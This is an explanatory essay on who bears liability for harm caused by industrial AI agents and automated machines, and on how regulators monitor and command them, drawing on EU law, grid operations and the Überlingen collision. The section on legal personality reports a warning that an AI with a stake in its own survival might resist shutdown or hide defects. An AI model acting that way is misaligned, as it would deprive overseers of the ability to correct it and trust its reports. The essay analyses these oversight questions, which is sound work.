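Suing a manufacturer in the EU is about to become easier. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must pass matching national laws by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

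Liability under the Directive is strict, and software counts as a product whether it runs inside a machine or in the cloud. The developer of the scheduling agent is therefore a manufacturer, as is a company that writes an agent for its own use. Free and open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

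A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after sale and how other products connected to it could foreseeably affect it. If orders from outside agents were foreseeable, the forklift's manufacturer could therefore hardly treat them as someone else's responsibility. But the manufacturer is liable for defects in another company's agent only if it authorised or consented to the connection, and making a forklift that can accept outside orders does not by itself amount to consent.

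The rules on evidence may help the cleaner most. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. The court must also make certain presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

- The product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence it must disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
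- The defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- Either or both of these hold if proof would be excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is likely.

The cleaner would not have to explain how the forklift's AI works. If a manufacturer sold a driverless forklift in 2028 without the supervisory function that the Machinery Regulation requires, a court would probably presume it defective. The same goes for a machine that lacks a log the law requires.

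A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale, unless the defect came from software or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may become important for AI, because a manufacturer could raise it for any rare failure that testing did not reveal. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

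The Directive leaves out much of what goes wrong in industry. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for work. If a company owns the cold store, it cannot recover the value of its thawed stock under the Directive, even if the level sensor was defective, and has to rely on its contract or on national law. Claims also expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, and many industrial machines run for longer. A substantial modification, which can include a software update, restarts the ten years.

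The Directive also targets manufacturers, importers and some sellers, not companies that simply use a machine. The factory would be liable under it only in special cases, such as if it had substantially modified the forklift. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with fault-based claims against users. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, seeing no prospect of agreement. EU law therefore gives the cleaner more help against the companies that made the machines than against the ones that chose to run them together.

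### Whose order it was

If the factory and the supplier sue each other, a court first has to decide whose act the agent's order was. In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for such questions, a template that states can copy into their own law. It covers transactions between machines (UN Information Service, 2024).

Under UNCITRAL's (2025) text and guide, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a machine's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions. To identify that person, a court can look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The call to the forklift would almost certainly be attributed to the supplier, even if the supplier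 rented its agent from a cloud company and did not know the agent would send the call that night.

An optional article covers unexpected actions by machines. Suppose the factory's purchasing agent normally orders 400 litres of cleaning fluid a month and one night orders 40,000. The seller cannot rely on the order if the factory could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the factory did not expect it. If the order had been for 600 litres, the seller would have had no reason to be suspicious, and the factory would have to pay.

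The second condition is harder to apply when the seller also uses an agent, because no person saw the order. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for establishing a company's state of mind when its machine acts, for example by looking at how the machine was programmed, but left the matter to judges.

The Model Law covers only contracts, and attributing an action to a company does not settle whether the company must pay for the harm. A court could use it to establish that the call was the supplier's act, but would need other law to decide the cleaner's claim. The Model Law does prevent a company from excusing a breach just because a machine caused it.

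Adoption of the Model Law seems to be at an early stage. UNCITRAL (2025) had no column for it in an overview of adoptions dated 26 May 2025, though states may have enacted it since. The Commonwealth's 2025 model law on digital trade, a separate template, includes automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Progress may be slow, judging by UNCITRAL's 2017 model law on electronic transferable records, such as digital bills of lading, which UNCITRAL says has led to legislation in 13 states.

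### Giving the machine legal personality

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, themselves responsible for making good any damage they cause. Parliament listed this as one option alongside compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

The best argument for treating robots as legal persons does not depend on their having minds. Companies have no minds either, but the law treats them as persons because it is useful to have something that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. A registered forklift with its own fund, paid for by its manufacturer and the companies that use it, would give the cleaner one defendant and one source of money, so she would not have to work out which company was at fault. Shipping law already has something similar. In many countries, people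 with certain claims connected to a ship can ask a court to seize and sell it.

Opponents reply that the money would still come from companies, and that the law could require companies to insure themselves instead. A company might also put a dangerous machine into a poorly funded "person" and treat the fund as the limit of its own liability, which would give it less reason to take care. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018. The Commission's expert group called legal personality unnecessary in 2019, and Parliament itself took the same position in 2020. UNCITRAL's guide likewise treats automated systems as tools without legal personality.

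In practice, a scheduling agent is also harder to register than a forklift, because it may run as a thousand copies one day and none the next.

A fund also would not deter a machine that has no interest in keeping it. Developers could try to create such an interest, but DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong stake in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide defects to keep its authority. In a chemical plant, such behavior could be worse than having a machine nobody can punish.

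### Harm beyond a company's means

Liability gives a company less reason to take care when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a precaution costs €50,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a €100 million explosion by one in a thousand. It prevents an average of €100,000 of harm a year, twice its cost. But a company with €10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it an average of only €10,000 a year. The precaution would not pay for itself unless the company had at least €50 million to lose.

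The Directive forbids limits on a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but a bankrupt company may be unable to pay. The Directive lets member states decide whether to compensate victims in such cases, preferably without public money.

The usual reply is to make insurance compulsory. If the company in the example must hold €100 million of cover, and its insurer cuts the premium by €100,000 a year for companies that take the precaution, the precaution again saves the company more than it costs. This works only if the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution, and if the required cover is large enough. With cover of only €30 million, the fair discount would be €30,000, less than the precaution costs.

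A few dangerous industries already combine strict liability with compulsory insurance. Under international conventions, victims of a nuclear accident generally claim against the plant's operator alone, even if a supplier was at fault. The owner of an oil tanker is strictly liable for most spills up to a limit, and a fund financed by companies that receive oil pays part of any remaining damage. These schemes cover a few well-defined activities. It would be harder to decide which of the many companies using AI agents in their plants should join such a scheme.

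Insurers also need to estimate the risk, but they have few past losses from AI agents that command equipment. Losses may also come all at once. An insurer might cover 1,000 plants that each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a €1 million accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will rarely see more than 20. If they all depend on whether one software update is faulty, it will most likely see none, but has a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 accidents costing €1 billion. The average cost is €10 million a year in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer.

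Insurers may therefore refuse to cover the risk. In the United States, standard policy wording available since January 2026 lets them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A company whose policy has this exclusion might be liable for everything its agent does without any insurance to cover it.

### Several companies in one chain

Suppose the cleaner's damages come to €600,000, and a court finds the forklift's manufacturer two-thirds responsible and the agent's developer one-third. The developer is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the cleaner gets €400,000. Under joint liability she can collect the full €600,000 from the forklift's manufacturer, which then bears the €200,000 it cannot recover from the developer.

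The Directive requires joint liability when two or more companies are liable under it for the same damage. This rule is good for the cleaner, who had no say in which companies worked together, but harder on a company that pays for mistakes it could not have prevented. It may also leave a small developer with little reason to be careful. When a larger manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product, the two may agree that the manufacturer will not reclaim any damages from the small company. The manufacturer then has to choose and test the software carefully, since it will pay for the defects.

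Liu (2026) argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that responsibility should follow control, and opposes "undifferentiated joint liability" along the supply chain. Model providers, platform companies, integrators and deployers would each have duties, including disclosure and incident reporting, in proportion to the decisions they make. A traceable record would link the model's version, the platform's components and the integrator's settings to what happened at the site.

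Liu writes mainly about jobs and market power, and does not work out who would compensate an injured worker. But the two approaches can be combined. Joint liability can make sure the cleaner gets her money, and the companies can then divide the bill according to how much control each had. Many legal systems already divide damages between defendants in a similar way, though without the technical record Liu wants. A company that knows it will bear a larger share for ignoring its duties also has a reason to carry them out before anyone is hurt.

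### Costs that arrive after the harm

Under the Directive, an injured person has three years to start a claim, counted from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A judgment may take years more. Meanwhile the scheduling agent could send thousands of further orders to forklifts at other sites.

An insurer can act sooner, because it can inspect a plant before agreeing to cover it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, built its business on such inspections when boiler explosions were common in American industry. Its engineers examined boilers, and owners had to correct dangerous faults to get or keep their cover. An insurer could likewise ask the factory to install a second level sensor, or require the supplier's agent to confirm that an aisle is clear before it calls a forklift.

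A boiler changes slowly between inspections, while a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight. The insurer would need to tie its cover to a particular version, or require notice of every update and the right to test it first.

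## The view that public bodies should monitor and command machines directly

The fifth view is that public bodies should monitor machines while they work and be able to command them in an emergency. An insurer, by contrast, knows only about the plants it covers and learns about them mainly from occasional visits.

One reason for direct monitoring and command is that machines make decisions faster than inspectors can check them. An energy agent that reviews its settings every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, and an inspector who spends a full day and night at the plant can watch 288 of them. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) argues that today's regulation assumes human institutions can keep up with whatever they regulate. Legislators write rules beforehand and investigators look for causes afterwards, but an investigation that ends two years after a machine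 acted cannot undo what it did. Rohde goes too far in concluding that rules written in advance cannot govern fast systems. A limit on a power station's sulphur emissions works however its controller burns the coal, but somebody has to keep measuring the emissions, and an annual visit is not enough for that.

Some dangers also become visible only when someone compares reports from many companies. The stuck level sensor at the frozen-food factory looked like bad luck. If the same model had stuck at forty plants that summer, each owner would have recorded one odd fault, and only a body that received all forty reports could have recognised that the product was defective.

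### Continuous monitoring of power station emissions

Power stations in the United States have reported to a regulator in this way since the 1990s. Under the Acid Rain Program, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives generating units tradable allowances, each of which permits them to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) explains that allowances keep a consistent value only if every unit's figures are accurate. The law therefore requires units to measure and record their emissions continuously.

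An analyser measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the chimney, and a second instrument measures how fast the gas flows. Each takes at least one reading every 15 minutes, and software turns the readings into hourly averages. The mass emitted in an hour is

*E* = 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × *C* × *Q*,

where *E* is in pounds, *C* is the concentration in parts per million and *Q* is the flow in standard cubic feet per hour. A large coal unit with a concentration of 200 parts per million and a flow of 60 million cubic feet emits 1,992 pounds. This is almost exactly one US ton, so the unit uses up about one allowance an hour.

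Part 75 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) sets the rules for checking these instruments. Every day the analyser samples two gases of known concentration, one near the bottom of its range and one near the top. If a reading is wrong by more than about 5 per cent of the range, the monitor is "out of control" and its data do not count until it passes a new check. Technicians test it at three concentrations every quarter, and once or twice a year testers compare it with a separate reference method. If the monitor reads consistently low in that comparison, the company must adjust its figures upwards, but it cannot adjust them downwards if the monitor reads high.

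Monitors still break down, and a company might be tempted to leave a broken one unrepaired during a month of high emissions. The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* removes most of that temptation by making the figure a company must report for a missing hour depend on how reliable its monitor has been.

| Share of operating hours with valid data | Length of gap | Concentration the company must report |
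|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average, or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average, or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if higher |
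| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the unit could produce |

Suppose the coal unit could produce at most 2,000 parts per million. If its monitor is in the bottom row, the company must surrender about ten allowances for each missing hour instead of one. The company can avoid the substitution by running a certified backup monitor, which another section of the eCFR allows.

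Companies send the hourly figures to the EPA electronically every quarter. After the end of the year, each company must hold an allowance for every ton it emitted. For each excess ton, it loses one of the next year's allowances and owes a penalty, which Congress set at $2,000 in 1990 and which has since more than doubled with inflation. The penalty is due without the EPA having to demand it.

Sulphur dioxide emissions from these power stations have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1990. The scheme caused only part of the drop, and cheap natural gas and later rules account for much of it. Sulphur dioxide is also unusually easy to monitor, because it leaves through a chimney and a ton from one plant is the same as a ton from another, but a company that tampers with the probe can still send false figures every hour.

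### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives regulators much less power than this view calls for. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, in enough detail to help people identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

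Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it has established a likely link to its system, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in any way that could hide the cause. For critical infrastructure, these duties will begin in practice in December 2027.

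The companies keep the logs until an authority asks for them. The factory's energy agent probably would not count as high-risk. If it did, the authority might hear about the thawed stock two weeks later, but it would not hear about the nine earlier afternoons when the tank nearly ran dry, because a near miss is not a serious incident. Yet a regulator would have the best chance of spotting a common fault early by looking at near misses across many plants.

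According to the European Parliament, the 2026 amendments allow the Commission's AI Office to remotely inspect the systems it supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This is closer to a live connection, but an inspection is still an occasional check. Where a sector has its own supervisor, a national body may be responsible instead.

### Supervision built into the data stream

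Some proposals would eliminate separate reports. In 2019 Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, proposed "embedded supervision" for financial markets that run on a shared digital ledger. Supervisors would read the ledger directly, so firms would not have to compile and deliver the same data again. Demand response could work similarly, because the grid operator and the aggregator already exchange time-stamped messages, and a regulator could receive a copy of each. The regulator would see every request and reduction but would still have no information about the water in the tank.

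Rohde's "Governance Twin" is a separate system that would run beside an AI system, compare its behaviour with what people expect, and give them a way to intervene. A regulator or an independent body could host it. It would not approve each decision or give commands of its own. Its main purpose is to detect drift, a series of small changes that each seem reasonable but are dangerous together. For example, an energy agent might let the tank fall a little lower every week without ever breaking a limit.

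Rohde's paper is conceptual and reports no trial. The hard part would be telling drift from ordinary change without too many false alarms, since a factory uses its tank differently in July than in January.

### Switching off rooftop solar in South Australia

South Australia's rules let a grid operator both monitor and command privately owned machines. On mild, sunny days, rooftop panels supply so much of the state's electricity that little demand remains for large power stations. Some of these stations must keep running to hold the grid stable, and they cannot run below a minimum output.

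Since 28 September 2020, anyone installing solar panels in South Australia has had to appoint a "relevant agent", a company that can disconnect the panels remotely. Regulations from the Government of South Australia (2024) require the owner to authorise the agent in writing and the agent to demonstrate its technology to the state's Technical Regulator. Owners cannot connect to the grid without authorising an agent, and they may have to pay for the service, as the Department for Energy and Mining's *Why is the Government of South Australia making these changes?* points out.

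An order starts with the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which governments and industry own jointly. AEMO instructs ElectraNet, which runs the high-voltage lines, and ElectraNet instructs SA Power Networks, which runs the local network. SA Power Networks then calls a named contact at each agent, who must be able to act within 15 minutes during daylight on any day, according to the Department for Energy and Mining's *How do I register as a Relevant Agent?* The agent sends the command to the inverter, the device that converts the panels' output for the grid. The department's *List of Relevant Agents* (2025) shows that agents send commands in different ways. One agent uses the manufacturer's online interface, while another uses Modbus, the old protocol with no check on the sender, through a box with a mobile connection.

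AEMO first used the chain on 14 March 2021, when work on a line in Victoria put South Australia at risk of being cut off from the national grid. AEMO's *Maintaining operational demand in South Australia on 14 March 2021* (2021) describes the sequence of events.

| Time | What happened | Demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 13:43 | Demand fell below the 400 MW minimum and stayed there | 393 |
| About 14:20 | SA Power Networks had agents disconnect about 14 MW of solar | 350 |
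| 14:31 | AEMO instructed ElectraNet to keep demand above 400 MW | 370 |
| 14:34 | ElectraNet instructed SA Power Networks | 370 |
| From 14:38 | SA Power Networks cut 17 MW at large sites directly and 40 MW by raising the voltage | 380 |
| 14:43 | Demand rose above the minimum | 403 |
| 16:45 | All the solar was back | 825 |

AEMO gave its order 48 minutes after demand fell below the minimum. Its procedure relied on forecasts, and these kept predicting a recovery that did not come. AEMO has since added a trigger based on actual demand. SA Power Networks could see the problem and had the agents act about 11 minutes before the formal order. This helped the grid, but it also meant that the first command went out before AEMO had used its emergency powers. (The company has a separate right under its connection agreements to disconnect equipment.)

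The agents delivered only a fifth of the cut. More than half came from raising the voltage on local lines, within safe limits, until some inverters switched themselves off. This method needs no internet connection and works on panels from before 2020, but the network company cannot choose whose panels stop.

### Half the inverters were out of reach

A harder test came in November 2022, when a storm brought down a transmission tower and cut South Australia off from the rest of the national grid for a week. AEMO ordered cuts to solar power on six days, for four to ten hours each time. AEMO's *Trip of South East* (2023) reports that about 517 MW of smaller solar systems had been installed under the new rules by then. SA Power Networks estimated that only 51 per cent of this capacity was online and able to respond. In routine tests, 75 to 80 per cent of online systems responded. These figures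 suggest that an order would reach about 200 of the 517 MW.

Many of the reasons were mundane. SA Power Networks' *CER Compliance Strategy* (2024) lists faulty installation, lost internet connections and changed Wi-Fi passwords. The company had almost no way to check whether equipment still complied once it was in use. Its contracts with larger generators provided for an audit every three years, but it had never done one.

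AEMO could not directly measure how much solar power was being cut, so it ordered the network companies to keep total demand, which they could measure, above a threshold. Its own software overestimated how much solar had stopped, and staff had to type in corrected figures. The large sites under SA Power Networks' direct control did much better. They responded as expected, and the company could confirm this from their readings, although it took 10 to 20 minutes to reach them all because of storm damage.

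The result was probably poor partly because households had no reason to notice when an inverter lost its connection, since they kept generating and selling power as before. Under the emissions scheme, by contrast, a power station with a broken monitor pays for the gap in its data.

South Australia's later rules require new inverters to be able to receive export limits that vary through the day, so the network company can match how much power a household sells to the spare capacity on the lines. ARENA's *Flexible Exports for Solar PV* (2021) describes the trial in which SA Power Networks developed this approach with another network company and several technology firms. An inverter that loses contact falls back to a low export limit, typically 1.5 kilowatts for a house. The panels can still supply the household, but the owner earns less until somebody fixes the connection. SA Power Networks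 still lists changed passwords and poor installation among the risks.

AEMO also commands much larger machines. Energy-Storage.news' *AGL's Torrens Island BESS in South Australia* reports that in March AEMO ordered a 250 MW battery at Torrens Island to follow its targets for seven hours because demand was again too low.

### Cutting large loads in Texas

Texas has the opposite problem, too much demand. In the 2021 freeze, millions of households lost power and at least 246 people died while some industrial sites kept their power, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. A state law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), now makes large customers share the cuts. It covers cuts that utilities make deliberately, not data centres that drop off the grid by themselves.

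The law requires the grid operator, ERCOT, to set up a service that pays customers of at least 75 MW to cut their use in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. If its market services run out, ERCOT may also direct a utility to make certain large customers either start their backup generators or reduce their load. This power applies to new or expanded connections above a threshold, normally 75 MW, where the backup can supply at least half the site's demand.

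The third measure is for when utilities have to cut customers off to prevent a wider collapse. Any customer that connects at transmission voltage after 2025 must have equipment in place beforehand that allows the utility to cut its load. This provision has no minimum size, although news reports often give 75 MW as the threshold for the whole law. The provision exempts critical gas facilities and critical industrial customers, and utilities must consult the customer as far as feasible.

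| Scheme | Who may give an order | What happens if the link fails | How a company or owner can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emissions monitoring | Nobody commands the plant through the monitor | The plant keeps running, and the company reports a substitute figure | Appeal to the EPA's appeals board, then the courts |
| AI Act | National authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a system | There is no live link, and the logs stay with the company | National courts |
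| South Australia, disconnection | AEMO or the state's emergency minister, through SA Power Networks and the agent | The inverter keeps generating | Complaint to the Technical Regulator |
| South Australia, flexible limits | SA Power Networks | The inverter falls back to a low export limit | Complaint to SA Power Networks or the energy ombudsman |
| Texas | ERCOT, through the local utility | The law leaves this to each utility's protocol | The law provides no appeal against a cut |

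In both places, an objection to an emergency order can have little effect before the machine stops. This is hard to avoid when the grid operator has only minutes to act. Companies have a better chance of arguing their case before an emergency, for instance by showing a Texas utility that their site should be classed as critical.

### A channel that attackers could use

A system that lets a grid operator reach thousands of inverters could let an intruder reach them too. While South Australia was cut off in November 2022, AEMO calculated that the state's grid could withstand the sudden loss of roughly 190 MW. The newer inverters online had a capacity of about 264 MW, and on a sunny afternoon they might have been producing about 190 MW. A false order that disconnected them all at once could have used up the whole margin. Better compliance would make such an attack more damaging, because more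 inverters would respond to the false order.

One reply is that manufacturers already connect to many inverters over the internet to monitor and update them, so giving up the public scheme would leave those connections open. The state considers security before it registers an agent. Using many agents limits how much equipment an intruder can reach through any one of them, but it leaves more companies to protect. AGL, an energy retailer, wanted SA Power Networks, rather than separate agents, to carry out the orders.

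The best protection is probably in the inverter itself, which could change its output gradually and wait a random few minutes before reconnecting, whatever order it receives. This would also help with flexible limits, where an attacker could make thousands of inverters fall back to their low limit by blocking the server, without forging an order. A slow, staggered response would give the grid operator time to bring in other power, but it would also delay genuine emergency orders.

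### Too much data for too few people

One emissions monitor produces up to 8,760 hourly figures a year for each pollutant. The EPA can check them by computer because every plant reports the same quantities in the same format. An AI agent's log might contain forecasts, messages to other agents and long passages of text, all in a form its supplier chose. Rohde cites a principle from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby and interprets it to mean that a regulator needs at least as much complexity and speed as the system it regulates. Taken literally, this would require every agency to match the computing power of every plant it supervises.

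A regulator can reduce the work by monitoring only a few quantities that matter to the public, such as tons of gas or megawatts of power. Even data from a sample of machines can be useful. AEMO's *Compliance of Distributed Energy Resources with Technical Settings* (2023) estimated that installers had set up only 37 per cent of new solar systems correctly in early 2022, which no single installer could have discovered. In a later submission to the Australian government, AEMO supported checking devices throughout their lives as well as when they are certified.

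Somebody still has to act on the data. The amended AI Act requires the Commission to give its AI Office adequate staff, money and equipment, but does not specify amounts. A regulator that collects data but does not read them may be worse off than one that collects none, because after an accident people will ask why it missed the warning.

### Sharing the blame

A company that obeys a public order can later say it had no choice. In March 2021 about 12,500 households lost their solar power without compensation and had to buy electricity from the grid, according to RenewEconomy's *Regulatory over-reach*. *Blunt Instrument*, a briefing from the energy research institute IEEFA, objected that nobody had calculated the likelihood of the danger used to justify such cuts. Australian electricity law generally protects AEMO, the energy market operator, from damages claims unless it acted negligently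 or in bad faith.

AEMO also wrote the official report on the event. It found that it had followed its procedures and taken all necessary actions, though it admitted that the order came later than it should have. The grid remained secure throughout, and AEMO attributes this partly to the cuts and partly to a safety margin and favourable conditions. An outsider cannot easily tell from this whether the cuts were necessary. A separate investigator would have less reason than AEMO to favour either answer.

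Supporters can reply that a public body need not take all the blame if it orders a result and leaves the choice of machine to the owner. Suppose the grid operator could order the frozen-food factory to cut 300 kilowatts in an emergency. The operator would have to justify the cut, and the factory would have to justify slowing the pump instead of, say, pausing a packing line. If the operator commanded the pump directly, it would also be responsible for what happened to a tank it did not know about.

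## Can a person step in soon enough?

A grid operator's order or a shift manager's refusal is useful only if it comes in time to change the outcome. The case for having a person approve or supervise important commands therefore depends on how quickly a process goes wrong, what the supervisor can see of it, and how much attention she has to spare.

### The time a supervisor needs

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it. She can change the outcome only if

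*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*,

where *T* is the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the last moment at which her action would still work. That moment usually comes before the damage. Take the driverless truck that travels at 10 metres per second and needs 35 metres to stop. If a pickup pulls out and stalls 60 metres ahead, the truck will hit it in six seconds. But a remote supervisor has only two and a half seconds to press the stop button, because after that the truck is too close to stop.

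| What goes wrong | Time left to act | Prospects for a person |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen-food factory's tank runs dry | 40 minutes from the slowdown | Good, if she can see the real water level |
| Two airliners converge, after the last onboard alert | Under 35 seconds | Fair, with a single rehearsed response |
| A pickup blocks a driverless truck's road | 2.5 seconds | Poor, unless she is already watching |
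| A short circuit occurs on a high-voltage line | About 0.1 seconds | None |

Circuit breakers normally disconnect a faulty high-voltage line in about half the time a person takes to press a button when an expected light comes on. Wider grid failures also leave people little time to step in. The one that blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025 took about half a minute from the first large loss of generation.

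People also vary a great deal in how quickly they take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control of a self-driving car when there was no emergency. The quickest responses took about 2 seconds and the slowest about 26 seconds. A designer who plans for the average driver leaves many others too little time.

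In slower processes, acting is often the quickest stage. In South Australia in March 2021, AEMO took 48 minutes to give its order, but 12 minutes later demand was back above the minimum. At the factory, anyone who had noticed the problem could have restored the pump's speed in a minute.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71. Both aircraft had a working TCAS unit, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When two equipped aircraft come dangerously close, their units coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and each issues its own crew an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

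A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. He did not know that the radar system's visual conflict warning was off because technicians were working on the system. The main telephone lines were also off, and the backup had a fault. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen, so he had to work at a second screen and on a second radio frequency while trying to telephone the airport.

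| Time (UTC) | Event | Seconds before collision |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew calls Zurich, with both aircraft at 36,000 feet on crossing courses | 321 |
| 21:33:24 | A controller in Karlsruhe gets a conflict alert but cannot reach Zurich by telephone | 128 |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment for an order that would keep the aircraft the required distance apart | 103 |
| 21:34:42 | Both TCAS units warn of nearby traffic | 50 |
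| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller orders the Tupolev to descend | 43 |
| 21:34:56 | The units advise the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | 36 |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order | 29 |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear | 13 |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | 0 |

The controller had 3 minutes and 38 seconds in which an ordinary order would have been enough, and he gave it a minute late. Speaking it took nearly eight seconds. The Tupolev was already starting down when its unit advised a climb. A copilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out the contradiction, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot mentioned the advisory again five seconds before the collision. (Aviation researchers use the term "authority gradient" for differences in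 rank that discourage junior staff from speaking up or keep others from listening. Tomašev and colleagues expect a similar problem with AI agents that are reluctant to challenge an instruction.)

The controller's second message placed the Boeing on the Tupolev's right, but it was coming from the left. He then thought he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus. Meanwhile the Boeing's captain was following his own advisory, so the Boeing and the Tupolev were both descending.

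The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed the advisory if the controller had not spoken first. If so, his late order was worse than no order. An order to climb would have matched the advisory, but he could not know which way the units would send each aircraft, because they did not report their advisories to the ground.

The investigators blamed the late order and the Tupolev's descent against the advisory, but also the staffing and the rules. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, yet also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. It gave the crew no clear instruction for when the two conflicted.

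### Whose order prevails

The conflict was foreseeable. In January 2001 a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend just before its collision-avoidance unit advised a climb. According to the US aviation regulator's account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the crew obeyed the controller while a DC-10 descended on its own unit's advice. The pilots saw each other and avoided a collision, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators sent their recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) a few weeks after Überlingen.

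ICAO strengthened its rules in March 2003, and the changes took effect that November. The current British text, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

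Under the rule, the controller is also not responsible for keeping an aircraft that is following an advisory apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again when the crew reports going back to its cleared route and the controller acknowledges the report. Authority and accountability therefore shift together, at moments both sides can recognise. A factory could adopt a similar rule for its cooling tank. If a float switch started the pump at full speed, orders to slow it would have no effect until somebody on site had confirmed the water level.

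It makes sense to rank the units above the controller in the last half-minute because they have fresher information and have already coordinated with each other. A crew that disobeys one spoils the plan for both aircraft. The units also do one narrow job, and engineers have tested them at it for decades. The same reasons would justify letting a float switch override a plant operator in an emergency, but they would not justify giving that power to an AI agent that chooses among many goals.

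### A clear rule and a slow response

Pilots still have to carry out the rule within seconds. Two researchers at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, checked how well they do it. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar data to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. By the stricter of their two scoring methods, pilots were correctly following only 22 per cent of climb advisories after eight seconds. The response was too weak in 58 per cent of cases, and in 18 per cent the aircraft went the wrong way. For all types of advisory together, pilots followed 38 per cent, as the pair report in *What's Going On Up There?*

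The eight-second test is strict, since the researchers calculate that a pilot in level flight who reacts in the expected five seconds needs another 3.1 to reach the full rate of descent. Results were much better after 12 seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* gives a higher overall figure from the same research, with 58.7 per cent of advisories flown correctly.

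About two-thirds of the advisories told a crew to level off, typically when the aircraft was approaching its assigned height and another was flying at the next level, so these figures do not mean that most pilots narrowly escaped a collision. FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL acknowledged the study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether incorrect responses reduced safety. But correct responses did leave more vertical distance between aircraft. Airline pilots train for this manoeuvre, so operators facing an unfamiliar fault in a plant would probably do worse.

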